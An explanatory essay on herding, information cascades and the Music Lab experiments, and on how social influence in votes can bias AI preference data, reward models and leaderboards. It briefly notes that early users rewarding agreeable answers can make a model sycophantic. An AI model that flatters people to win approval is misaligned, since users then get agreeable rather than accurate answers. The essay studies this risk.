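# Herding in Upvotes and Ratings, and What It Means for AI Preference Data

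## How votes are collected and how earlier votes reach later voters

Many websites let people vote on what others post and show the running total next to each item. Readers who can see the total tend to vote differently from readers who cannot. Part of the difference is herding, which means voting in the direction of earlier votes because of those votes rather than the item's quality. Researchers have studied herding mostly with songs, comments and product reviews. It now matters for AI because companies use votes and ratings to train and rank language models.

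Suppose someone on a forum asks how to free a rusted bolt, and two people post equally good answers within the same minute, one recommending heat and the other penetrating oil. A passer-by reads the answer about heat and clicks the up arrow beside it. That click is an upvote, a mark of approval. Reddit, the large public site that Pew Research Center (2016) studied, also has a down arrow for disapproval. An item's score is its public total, usually upvotes minus downvotes. The answer about heat is now one point ahead, and the forum moves it to the top.

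Everyone who opens the thread afterwards sees the answer about heat first. Some read no further. Others read both answers, can't decide, and vote for the one that somebody already liked. By evening the heat answer might have a score of 40 and the other 12, and a stranger with a rusted bolt would reasonably conclude that heat works better. If the passer-by had read the other answer first, the scores could well have been reversed.

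The undecided readers were under social influence, which is any change in a person's judgment or choice that comes from learning what others judged or chose. They were also herding, because they moved in the direction of the earlier vote. A contrarian who downvotes an answer because its score looks too high is also under social influence, but is moving against the earlier votes instead of herding. The readers who stopped after the top answer may have been under no social influence. They found the answer helpful and voted for it, perhaps without looking at the score. Their votes still went to the answer about heat because of its place on the page. This is a position effect, in which items higher in a list get more attention and votes whatever their quality.

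The thread shows path dependence: the final result depends on the order of early votes and chance differences among them. It also shows cumulative advantage, where past success raises the chance of further success through influence, visibility or resources. Herding can cause both, but so can a sorted list, even if every reader votes honestly, so hiding the vote counts does not by itself make the votes independent.

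A lopsided score doesn't prove herding, though. If heat really is the better method, 40 people could each have worked that out alone, and the finished page would look the same. Herding occurs when people vote differently than they would have without seeing the earlier votes, and the final totals can't show whether that happened. Sinan Aral, a management researcher at MIT, made this point to MIT News when explaining why he and two colleagues had randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site. Herding and honest agreement can also occur together. A slightly better answer may get its first few votes on merit and many more because people saw those votes, so herding can exaggerate a real difference as easily as it can create a false one.

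### What preference data is for

Preference data records which of several AI outputs, or texts used in their place, people or models judged better. Developers need it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with such data, notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a model to learn the pattern. Each comparison shows only that the winner was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

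In training, preference data is mainly used to build a reward model, which learns to predict which output people would prefer. Developers then use the reward model to train other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. A reward model can grade far more answers than any group of people could read, so whatever swayed the original voters can affect the scores of many answers they never saw. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used among the things a reward model combines into a single number.

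The other use is ranking models. If enough people compare answers from enough models, the results produce a league table, which developers and customers consult to see which model is ahead.

### Four ways of collecting it

The cheapest source of preference data is public upvotes that already exist. Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset from 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, taken from 18 forums on subjects from baking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the label marks which one Reddit's users collectively preferred, based on the comments' scores (one plus upvotes minus downvotes). Although people wrote all of the comments, the researchers intended the dataset for training AI reward models.

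Paid pairwise comparison is slower and costs much more. A developer signs a contract with a data company, and the two agree on detailed instructions. Labelers then talk to a model and choose between two of its answers. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while others use an eight-point scale with no tie option. Trainers commonly reduce the choice to a win and a loss. Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, which is small for the industry, with data arriving in weekly batches over roughly six weeks.

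Chat products can collect ratings from their users through the familiar thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a response. ChatGPT also occasionally shows a user two responses side by side and asks which is better. Some products record what users do instead of asking them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. The autocomplete system handles over 400 million requests a day.

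In a blind battle on Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The vote is blind because the visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after casting it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because they could not expect so many different users to apply the same grading standard. The votes feed a public leaderboard. Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard as of November 22.

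### How an earlier vote reaches a later voter

Earlier votes reach later voters most directly through the displayed score. A reader can see 40 next to one answer and 12 next to the other before reading either. The Stanford dataset's creators concede that their labels may not match what Reddit users would have produced by voting independently, because scores are public during voting.

The order of a list affects even people who ignore the scores. Reddit puts the highest-scoring comments at the top by default, and it ranks posts by both score and age. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of two posts that each have a score of 8, with the one from 30 minutes ago ranked above the one from an hour ago. An early vote therefore helps a post more than the same vote would later. The order also depends on how a site combines upvotes and downvotes. *Answer scoring and ordering*, from the question-and-answer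 network Codidact, places an answer with seven upvotes above one with nine upvotes and two downvotes, although subtracting the downvotes would give both a score of seven. When scores on Codidact did tie, the older answer seemed to come first, and a user asked in *Randomize order of answers with same score* for the site to shuffle them.

In side-by-side comparisons, the answer on the left may have an advantage. But as long as the site picks the sides at random, earlier votes don't affect which answer gets it, so they can't influence later voters through placement.

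Earlier votes can influence a reader through the name or reputation attached to an item, even when the page displays no votes. A reader who recognizes a forum regular, or knows that a certain model tops the leaderboards, may judge the item partly by that record. Reputation also comes from other sources, such as advertising and personal experience, so a judgment based on a name only partly reflects earlier votes. Blind battles are designed to prevent this influence by hiding the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which uses Arena's votes as its data, lists among the site's advantages that a person "cannot judge a model by its reputation". However, a voter who recognizes a model's style can still do so.

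The last way earlier votes reach later voters is by changing what is shown or how the model behaves. On Reddit, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings, which leaves it little chance of regaining votes. One reason Arena can retire a model from its battles is that several providers offer cheaper models that score strictly better, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Past votes then help determine which models future visitors can compare.

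An AI model can change while people are rating it, whereas a song or a forum comment normally doesn't. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are currently training, so a labeler in week five may be judging a model that the labels from week two helped to shape. The fastest example is Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. Someone who uses it in the afternoon is using a model that the morning's users helped to shape. That person doesn't see or copy anyone's rating, so this isn't herding, but it may still be path dependence. If early users reward agreeable answers, later users will be choosing among more agreeable answers, even if they choose independently.

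| Way of collecting | Displayed score | Order of the list | Name or reputation | Change in what is shown or how the model behaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public upvotes | Open | Open | Open, through usernames | Open: sites can hide low-scoring comments |
| Paid pairwise comparison | Normally closed | Closed if sides are random | Closed if the interface hides model names | Open: later batches can come from a retrained model |
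| Ratings inside chat products | Normally closed | Normally closed | Open: users know the product | Open: feedback can alter the model |
| Blind battles | Closed during the vote | Closed if sides are random | Closed until the vote, unless the voter recognizes the model | Open: scores affect which models stay in |

"Open" in the table means only that a route exists. Experiments are needed to measure how much influence passes along it, which can be almost none. The last column is open in every row because hiding information from voters doesn't close that route. To close it, a developer would have to keep the model and the selection fixed while votes are collected. Arena does this partly, since many of its models are fixed versions, but the line-up of models keeps changing.

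### From comparisons to scores

A pile of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. Arena, like many reward models, gets from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. (This score is an estimate of strength, unlike the running total on a forum.) In the form familiar from chess ratings, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

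P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B - score A)/400))

A model's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two models' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. On the November 22 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth with 1,502. The 25-point lead gives Gemini 4 Carbon a chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), so it should win about 54 of every 100 votes between them. If four of those votes went to Claude Fable 5.2 instead, the two would be tied.

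In practice, the votes are known and the scores are not, so a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts the ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the research group that then ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which fits the whole history at once and assumes that each model's strength stays constant. The order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the scores, but this removes path dependence only from the calculation. If an early vote changed how a later person voted, the calculation still uses the changed vote.

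Reward models use the same curve, but they compute a score for any answer from its text, including answers that nobody has voted on. A leaderboard only gives each model a single score. The effect of herding on a reward model therefore depends on why the first voters chose as they did. If luck alone decided which answer got the first upvote and the crowd followed, the wrong winners would have nothing in common. Over many pairs, the damage would mostly be noise, which makes the reward model less accurate without biasing it in any direction. If the first voters instead shared a taste, say for short answers that they could finish quickly, herding would amplify that taste, and the reward model would learn it as if the whole crowd had held it.

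## Models of how early choices shape later ones

A crowd can settle on the wrong answer even when everyone in it reasons well. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this independently. In their models, people choose one after another. Each person may have some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Eventually the visible choices outweigh any one person's evidence, and from then on everyone does best by ignoring their own evidence and copying. The resulting run of identical choices is called an information cascade.

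### A cascade, step by step

Suppose that heat is the better method in the forum thread about the rusted bolt, but no reader knows this for certain. Readers arrive one at a time with no initial leaning, and each votes for one of the two answers. Each also has a private signal, perhaps a memory of a stuck bolt, that points to the better method 70% of the time. The signals are independent, and readers can see earlier votes but not each other's signals.

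Ana votes first. She has only her own signal, so she follows it, and anyone who sees her vote can tell what it was. Ben votes next. If his signal agrees with Ana's vote, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, he has two equally reliable signals that conflict, so he flips a coin.

Cleo votes next. If Ana and Ben voted differently, their votes cancel out and she follows her own signal, as Ana did. But suppose they both voted for heat and Cleo's signal favors oil. Ana certainly had a signal for heat. Ben probably did too, though he may have had a signal for oil and flipped a coin. Together, their votes are slightly stronger evidence than Cleo's signal, so she should put the chance that heat is better at about 57%, and she votes for heat. She would have done the same with a signal for heat, so later readers learn nothing about her signal from her vote. Every one of them is therefore in the same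 position as Cleo.

| After two votes | How it happens | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cascade | Both signals right, or Ana's right and Ben's coin lands on heat | 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 59.5% |
| Wrong cascade | Both signals wrong, or Ana's wrong and Ben's coin lands on oil | 0.3 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% |
| No cascade yet | Signals differ and Ben's coin goes against Ana | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |

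If the first two votes split, the next two readers start again with the same odds. The long-run chance of a correct cascade is therefore 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%, and about 25% of cascades are wrong. Almost every thread ends up in a cascade, since the chance that ten readers vote without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400.

If 101 readers with the same kind of signal vote without seeing one another's votes, each is still right only 70% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 threads. Seeing the votes raises each later reader's accuracy from 70% to about 75%, but makes the total unreliable as a guide for everyone else. Banerjee calls this harm the "herd externality". It arises because people who copy others withhold evidence that later people could have used.

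His restaurant example is more extreme. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and all of them start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine have a signal for B, but the one person with a signal for A happens to choose first and picks A. The second person's signal for B cancels out that choice, so the slight initial leaning toward A leads the second person to pick A too. The second person would have picked A with either signal, so the rest of the line learns nothing from that choice, and all hundred people eat at A.

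Running vote totals on a forum are enough to start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people in the coin-flip model don't need to know the order of the earlier choices, only how many more people chose one side than the other. Once one side leads by two, a cascade starts and later votes add no information. A reader who understood the process would be 75% sure that the leading option was right, whether it led by two votes or 2,000.

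The 25% failure rate applies when readers with a conflicting signal flip a coin. If they always trusted their own signal instead, only about 16% of cascades would be wrong. The order of voting matters too. If everyone knew that Ana's signal was even slightly better than theirs, Ben would copy her whatever his own signal, and every later vote would depend on what Ana remembered. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory, mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority.

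A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can break it. A public report slightly less reliable than one reader's signal can make the next reader consult their own signal again. For signals that are right 75% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the 1,000th person would have an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade with no public reports, 86% with an average of one report along the way, and 98% with ten.

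### Copying in proportion

In a cascade, every later vote goes the same way. In the bolt thread, heat led oil 40 to 12, so some readers evidently kept voting for oil. A reinforcement model, in which each vote for an option raises the chance of another without making it certain, fits such threads better than a cascade does.

Pólya's urn, the simplest case, starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with an extra ball of the same color, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls settles down, but nobody can predict where. With this start, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. The possible shares are already equally likely after two draws. The chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the chance of two blacks is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The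 first draw moves the share of red from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Red's share has no tendency to return to its starting value, because the chance of drawing red always equals red's current share. Voting would work this way only if every reader copied earlier votes and had no opinion of their own, and the final score would then reflect early luck alone.

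Hisakado and Mori (2009), in *Phase transition and information cascade in a voting model*, added voters with opinions. Their copycats choose each option with a probability equal to its current share of the votes, and their independent voters ignore the count. Let q be the independent appeal of option A, meaning the chance that an independent voter picks it. Let x be A's current share and s the strength of influence, here the fraction of voters who are copycats. The chance that the next vote goes to A is

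(1 − s)q + s x

When s = 0, everyone votes independently, and when s = 1, the model becomes the urn model. The formula also fits a population in which every voter relies partly on the count and partly on their own view.

The difference between that chance and A's current share, x, is (1 − s)(q − x), so the share tends to rise when it is below A's appeal, q, and fall when it is above. But the nth vote makes up only 1/n of the total, so on average it closes (1 − s)/n of the gap between x and q. Multiplying together the fractions of the gap that remain after each vote shows that an early deviation shrinks roughly as n^−(1−s). The table shows how much of the gap left by the first vote remains, on average, later on.

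| Votes so far | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 35% | 67% | 100% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 11% | 43% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 27% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 0.1% | 6.8% | 100% |

Suppose 60% of independent voters would choose heat, but the first vote goes to oil. Heat's average share passes one half after about 15 votes if s = 0.3, but only after about 11,000 if s = 0.8. The bolt thread had 52 votes by evening. At s = 0.8, almost half of the initial gap between heat's average share and 60% would have remained at that point.

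These are averages over many threads, and individual threads scatter around them. Strong copying makes the scatter last longer too. Hisakado and Mori found that when copycats are a minority, the scatter shrinks as fast as it would if every voter were independent, but when they make up half of the voters or more, it shrinks more slowly.

### Permanent lock-in or slow correction

The urn model and an undisturbed wrong cascade both lock in permanently, so collecting more votes of the same kind never brings the better option back. In the mixed model, scores correct slowly whenever s is below 1, and collecting more votes eventually repairs them.

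How people copy can matter more than how many of them do it. Hisakado and Mori (2011), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, replaced the proportional copycats with voters who always back whichever option is ahead, however small its lead. If 70% of independent voters favor heat (q = 0.7) but oil is ahead, heat gets votes only from independent voters. Its share of new votes is then (1 − s)q, where s is the share of voters who copy. Oil can stay ahead forever if heat's share is below one half, which happens when s exceeds 1 − 1/(2q), or about 0.29 in this example. At s = 0.4, heat ends up with 42% of the votes in about 18% of threads and 82% in the rest. Proportional copying leaves no such lasting wrong lead, even at s = 0.8.

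*The marginal majority effect* (2024) states a similar condition in terms experimenters can measure. The wrong option can lock in when a bare lead sways people more than the difference in quality does. In the example with s = 0.4, oil's lead brings it 40 of every 100 new votes from copiers. The other 60 voters split 42 to 18 for heat, a margin of 24, so oil keeps its lead. Data from choices about facts and about taste fitted the prediction, and groups corrected themselves when a bare lead swayed people less than the quality difference did.

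*Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) is more optimistic. It argues that anyone who blames social influence for the lasting success of poor products has to explain what made the feedback strong enough to prevent correction. Supporting evidence comes from Music Lab, an experiment in which separate groups chose among unfamiliar songs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the experiment that found popularity moving back toward independent judgments. The models allow both lasting distortion and correction, so they don't settle the dispute. The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to a lead, and on whether they respond to its size or only to which option is ahead.

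Vote totals from a single moment can't show whether a thread is correcting slowly or has locked in. Suppose heat has 44% of 1,000 votes, although 60% of independent voters would choose it. If the thread is correcting slowly at s = 0.8, about 47% of the next votes should go to heat. If it has locked in, the figure stays at 44%. Detecting that difference takes about another thousand votes, which most threads never get. Experiments have the same problem. In an experiment with about 50 people, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011), *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, found that convergence became extremely slow as the share who could copy others neared 100%, but they needed a simulation of a million voters to show two separate lasting outcomes.

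In cascade theory, if a few people occasionally have near-conclusive evidence, someone eventually breaks every run of wrong choices and the crowd ends up right. But Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that this learning can be so slow that an observer could not distinguish it from learning that had stopped.

### Where real voters differ

Forums meet almost none of the assumptions of the basic cascade model, in which everyone votes exactly once, in a fixed order, after getting a signal without effort, and one option is better for everybody.

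People choose whether to vote, so a score doesn't show how many readers saw an answer without voting on it. In one model in the survey, people see only how many others adopted something, not how many declined it. Cascades can then run only in favor of adoption, since a low count might just mean that few people have arrived. Someone who knows they are late can infer more. If a two-year-old answer has only three upvotes, many readers were probably unimpressed, which can't be inferred from three upvotes in the first minute.

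People also choose what to look at, and looking takes effort. Suppose Ben has to spend a minute testing the methods to get his signal. Even a result that contradicted Ana would only leave him undecided, so he skips the test and copies her. Everyone after him does the same, so a thousand votes reflect only Ana's evidence. On a sorted page, whatever is ahead also gains votes from its position, and this effect would show up as part of s in the mixed model.

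Real voters also don't discount copied votes as carefully as Cleo did. The survey describes correlation neglect, which is treating other people's choices as independent when they share a source. A reader who took a lead of 2,000 for 2,000 separate opinions would be nearly certain of the answer, and a modest public correction wouldn't change their mind. Among such voters, a cascade becomes harder to overturn as it grows, so wrong cascades lose the fragility that gives them a chance to end.

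Star ratings allow more than two choices, and finer scales usually help because voters can express some doubt. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the typical error of a crowd's final choice on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming that signals are right 70% of the time and that penalties grow with the square of the error. Going from three choices to five cut the error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. The error is large with three choices because the first person picks the middle as the safe option, whatever their signal. That choice reveals nothing, so everyone else picks the middle too.

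The assumption that fits preference data worst is that one option is better for everybody. A vegetarian's choice of restaurant means something different to another vegetarian than to a meat-eater. In an example from the survey, half the population wants the opposite of what the other half wants and nobody can tell who is who, so people learn nothing from each other's choices. A wide range of tastes can also protect a crowd, because people with strong preferences keep voting their own way and their votes remain informative. Differences in taste also change what q means in the mixed model. If q is 0.6, the other 40% of voters prefer the other answer and haven't made a mistake. If early luck pushes the share up to 0.8, the more popular answer still ranks first, but voters appear to agree more than they do.

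## Laboratory and web experiments with parallel groups

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They filled one urn with twice as many light balls as dark and another with twice as many dark as light, then secretly picked one of the urns. Participants took turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting the ball back and announcing which urn they thought it was, and they earned money if they were right. Like Cleo in the bolt thread, later participants knew what earlier ones had guessed but not what they had drawn. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made copying rational.

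But people don't copy as reliably as the model assumes. Goeree and colleagues (2007) ran a similar task with 20 or 40 people in each line, and Arnout van de Rijt reanalyzed their results in *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes*. When about 90% of the earlier participants had chosen the wrong urn, 77% of the next ones chose it too, compared with 57% when about 64% had chosen it. The wrong guesses swayed people, but not enough to stop the wrong majority from shrinking.

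An urn task has a right answer, whereas people voting on a website may simply like different things. Website votes can also come from thousands of people, so even a sequence of 40 people in an urn experiment is short by comparison.

### Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* on a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs and download the ones they liked for free. Most participants were young Americans who came from Bolt, a site for teenagers.

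The songs had to be unknown so that outside fame wouldn't affect participants' choices. The researchers sampled about 200 bands from a music-hosting site, dropped those that were already too popular, and ended up with 48 that neither a college radio DJ nor Bolt's music editor recognized. They also asked participants about three bands they had left out and a fourth, Peter on Fire, that didn't exist. About 14% said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a higher share than for two of the three real bands.

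The site randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent condition, where they couldn't see anyone else's choices. It split the other 80% equally among eight parallel worlds, which were separate groups choosing from the same songs. Everyone saw a menu of band names and song titles. In the eight worlds, the menu also showed how many times people in that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and participants didn't know that other worlds existed. They clicked a title to hear the song, rated it from one to five stars, and then decided whether to download it.

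The researchers ran this design twice, with different song layouts. In the grid experiment, 7,149 people saw the songs in three columns, in an order shuffled for each person. A popular song had a higher download count next to it but no better position on the page. In the ranked-list experiment, 7,192 people saw a single column. The eight worlds listed the most downloaded songs first, while the independent condition kept a random order. In both experiments, each world had about 700 participants and the independent condition had about 1,400.

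The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition. Quality in this sense means only what these participants chose when they couldn't see others' choices, and Salganik and Watts later used the more modest term "appeal".

Friends could still talk to each other, so the researchers excluded data from anyone who had heard about a specific song from a friend, and anything a person did more than two hours after registering. Any remaining influence between worlds would probably have made them more alike, so the measured differences are, if anything, too small.

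### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Inequality is how unevenly downloads are spread across songs within one world. Unpredictability is how much a song's share of downloads varies between worlds. A made-up example with three songs and three worlds shows how to calculate both.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Average gap between worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 20 points |
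| Song B | 30% | 60% | 45% | 20 points |
| Song C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Gini coefficient | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | |

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists also use for incomes. When the shares add up to 1, it is

G = (sum of the gaps between all pairs of songs) / (number of songs)

In World 1, the gaps in download share are 0.3 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C. They add up to 1, and dividing by the number of songs, three, gives a G of 0.33. If all songs had equal shares, G would be 0. If one song took every download, G would be 0.67 with three songs and 0.98 with 48.

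Unpredictability is instead based on the gaps between a song's shares in different worlds. Song A's share differs by 30 points between Worlds 1 and 2 and by 15 points in each of the other two pairings, so its average gap is 20 points. Averaging over the three songs gives an unpredictability of 13.3 points. Worlds 1 and 2 have the same inequality but different winners, so one measure can't replace the other.

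Two groups of 700 people would differ a little by chance even if nobody saw any counts. To measure this chance difference, the researchers made the independent condition twice as large as a world, split it at random into two halves of about 700 people, and measured the gap between them. They repeated the split and measurement 1,000 times.

### What the counts did

The table gives the results for both experiments. The Gini coefficients come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), and the unpredictability figures come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

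| | Grid, no counts | Grid, counts | List, no counts | List, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

All 16 worlds were more unequal than the independent condition of the same experiment. Every ranked-list world was more unequal than every grid world. Salganik and Watts compare the increase in inequality from the grid experiment to the ranked-list experiment with the difference in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

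The unpredictability figures look small because 48 songs share the downloads, so an average song gets only about 2%. A typical gap between two ranked-list worlds is 1.3 percentage points, or about 60% of that average share. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the ranked-list experiment than in the grid experiment, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The counts changed what people clicked on. In the grid worlds, participants had about a 20% chance of listening to whichever song was most popular at the time and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the ranked-list worlds, the chances were almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle.

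Some of that jump is a position effect. Krumme and colleagues found that people in the independent condition of the ranked-list experiment also clicked more on songs near the top, although the order was random and they saw no counts. In the worlds, the leading song had both the highest count and the top position, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The grid experiment is therefore the cleaner test of social influence, and its effects, though real, are much smaller. The participants also differed, with 36% female in the grid experiment and 74% in the ranked-list experiment.

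### How far quality limited success

Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs also had the least predictable share of downloads, because they sometimes dominated the market and sometimes did only moderately well.

Salganik and Watts later measured how well songs' appeal could predict their success. A forecaster who guesses that all 48 songs will get the same share in one of the ranked-list worlds makes errors that add up to 0.77 on average, on a scale where the worst possible total is 2. Knowing each song's share in the independent condition reduces the total to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

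Not all of the remaining error is luck. Popularity was much more unequal in the worlds than in the independent condition, so the forecast would be wrong about the size of the hits even if the songs ranked exactly by appeal. A forecaster who knew that counts exaggerate differences could have done better by spreading the predictions further apart.

Luck also tends to cancel out over several worlds. When Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across all eight worlds, the averages from the grid and ranked-list experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Similar crowds liked similar songs in both experiments, but nobody could have calculated those averages with data from only one world.

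In the same paper, Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, most of them recruited by emailing participants in an unrelated study. This was enough to fill only two worlds and an independent condition. The new participants were older and more international, and they liked the songs less, giving them 2.6 stars on average instead of 3.3. As before, showing the counts made success more unequal and less predictable, but the most popular songs were different. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier ranked-list worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

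A song's success with one crowd barely predicted its success with the other. Compared with guessing equal shares, using a world from the new experiment to forecast one of the earlier ranked-list worlds reduced the error by 2%, and forecasting in the other direction increased it by 3%. Appeal predicted success better within the new experiment, where it reduced the error by 38%. Unpredictability was also lower there, possibly because participants listened to 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 before, so good songs were less likely to go unheard.

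### Turning the ranking upside down

In Music Lab, the early leaders got ahead partly on merit. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested what happens when the lead is false, using 12,207 participants. In two of the experiment's worlds, they let popularity build and then inverted the download counts. The top song swapped its count and its place in the list with the last song, the second song with the 47th, and so on. After that, the site recorded downloads accurately.

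For most songs, appearing popular led to more downloads, so the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered. Van de Rijt looked at each pair of songs that had traded counts. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the trade had put the less appealing song ahead, and in all 20 that song's lead shrank in both worlds. The song that had fallen from first to last was at the bottom of a page that listeners had to scroll down. Even so, among the second half of the later participants, it got 75 downloads to its replacement's 74 in one world, and 99 to 58 in the other.

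A false lead can attract extra votes even as it shrinks, as in the mixed model of proportional copying. In van de Rijt's example, 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but it happens to have 95% of the early votes. At s = 0.5, 55% of the next group will choose it, which is more than would choose it on their own but less than its early share. A wrong option can lock in only if the next group chooses it at least as often as earlier groups did.

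### Did the worlds correct themselves?

Van de Rijt then checked whether the rankings also corrected themselves in the original Music Lab worlds, where nobody had tampered with the counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking in the independent condition. If the leading songs' positions were becoming fixed, the later downloads should have been no closer to that ranking than the earlier ones.

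In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, the song rankings were closer to those in the independent condition in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Hashemi and colleagues, who ran a version of Music Lab with language models as the participants, recalculated the averages from the human data. In the grid experiment, the mean rank correlation with the independent condition rose from 0.633 in the first half to 0.773 in the second. In the ranked-list experiment, it rose from 0.575 to 0.660.

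Those correlations could not have reached 1, because each half contains only about ten downloads per song and small counts are noisy. Van de Rijt therefore drew samples of the same size from the independent condition to estimate how high the correlation would be if nobody saw download counts. For the second half, it was 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the ranked-list experiment. By the end, the correlation in the grid worlds was almost that high, while in the ranked-list worlds it was still about 0.09 lower.

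Only one world moved the other way, in the ranked-list experiment. There, a song that was unremarkable in the other worlds got more downloads in both halves than the song that came first in all of them. Van de Rijt admits that this conflicts with self-correction, but a single world can't show whether the result was lock-in or noise.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared the first 30 people in each world with everyone who came after them. In the grid experiment, the early choices correlated only weakly with later shares (0.32), while appeal correlated strongly with the worlds' shares (0.74). In the ranked-list experiment, the correlations were 0.72 for the early choices and 0.56 for appeal. The first 30 people made only about 40 downloads in total. Those downloads partly reflect appeal, so the 0.72 isn't due only to luck, but sorting the list gave a few early choices much more weight.

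Salganik and colleagues, however, doubted that more participants would have changed their results much, because their measure of unpredictability was fairly stable by the end of both experiments. This is compatible with self-correction, because van de Rijt measured the order of the songs, while Salganik and colleagues measured each song's share of downloads. The same song can rank first in two worlds with 8% of the downloads in one and 15% in the other. When Krumme and colleagues simulated a ranked-list world with 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, unpredictability fell only from about 1.2 points to 0.8, whereas without counts it practically disappeared.

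If a preference label taken from upvotes only marks which of two comments has the higher score, it can stay correct even when herding greatly exaggerates the lead. It is least reliable for close pairs, and van de Rijt found that songs of similar appeal were still ranked in opposite orders in different worlds when the experiments ended.

### A false lead that ran its course

None of these experiments ran long enough for the results to settle, so van de Rijt set up one that did. He paid 5,068 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to pick one option from each of seven pairs, such as two wallpapers or two movie stars running for president. Among people who saw no vote counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. Another group saw counts that started with a false lead for that option, with more than 100 votes against fewer than 10.

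The first 100 people in the group with counts chose the weaker option about half the time. In the mixed model, that corresponds to an s of very roughly 0.3, where early deviations fade quickly. They did fade, and after about 3,450 people the better option had won all seven contests. In six of them, the split was statistically indistinguishable from that among people who saw no counts.

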